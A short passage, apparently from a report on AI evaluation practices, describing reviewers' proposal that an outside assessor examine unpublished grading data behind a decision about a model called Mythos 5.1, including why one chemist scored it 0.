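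The reviewers proposed that an outside assessor see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. The assessor could keep the dangerous details confidential. With the individual grades and written reasons, the assessor could check, for example, whether the chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 had found a fault that the other two missed.
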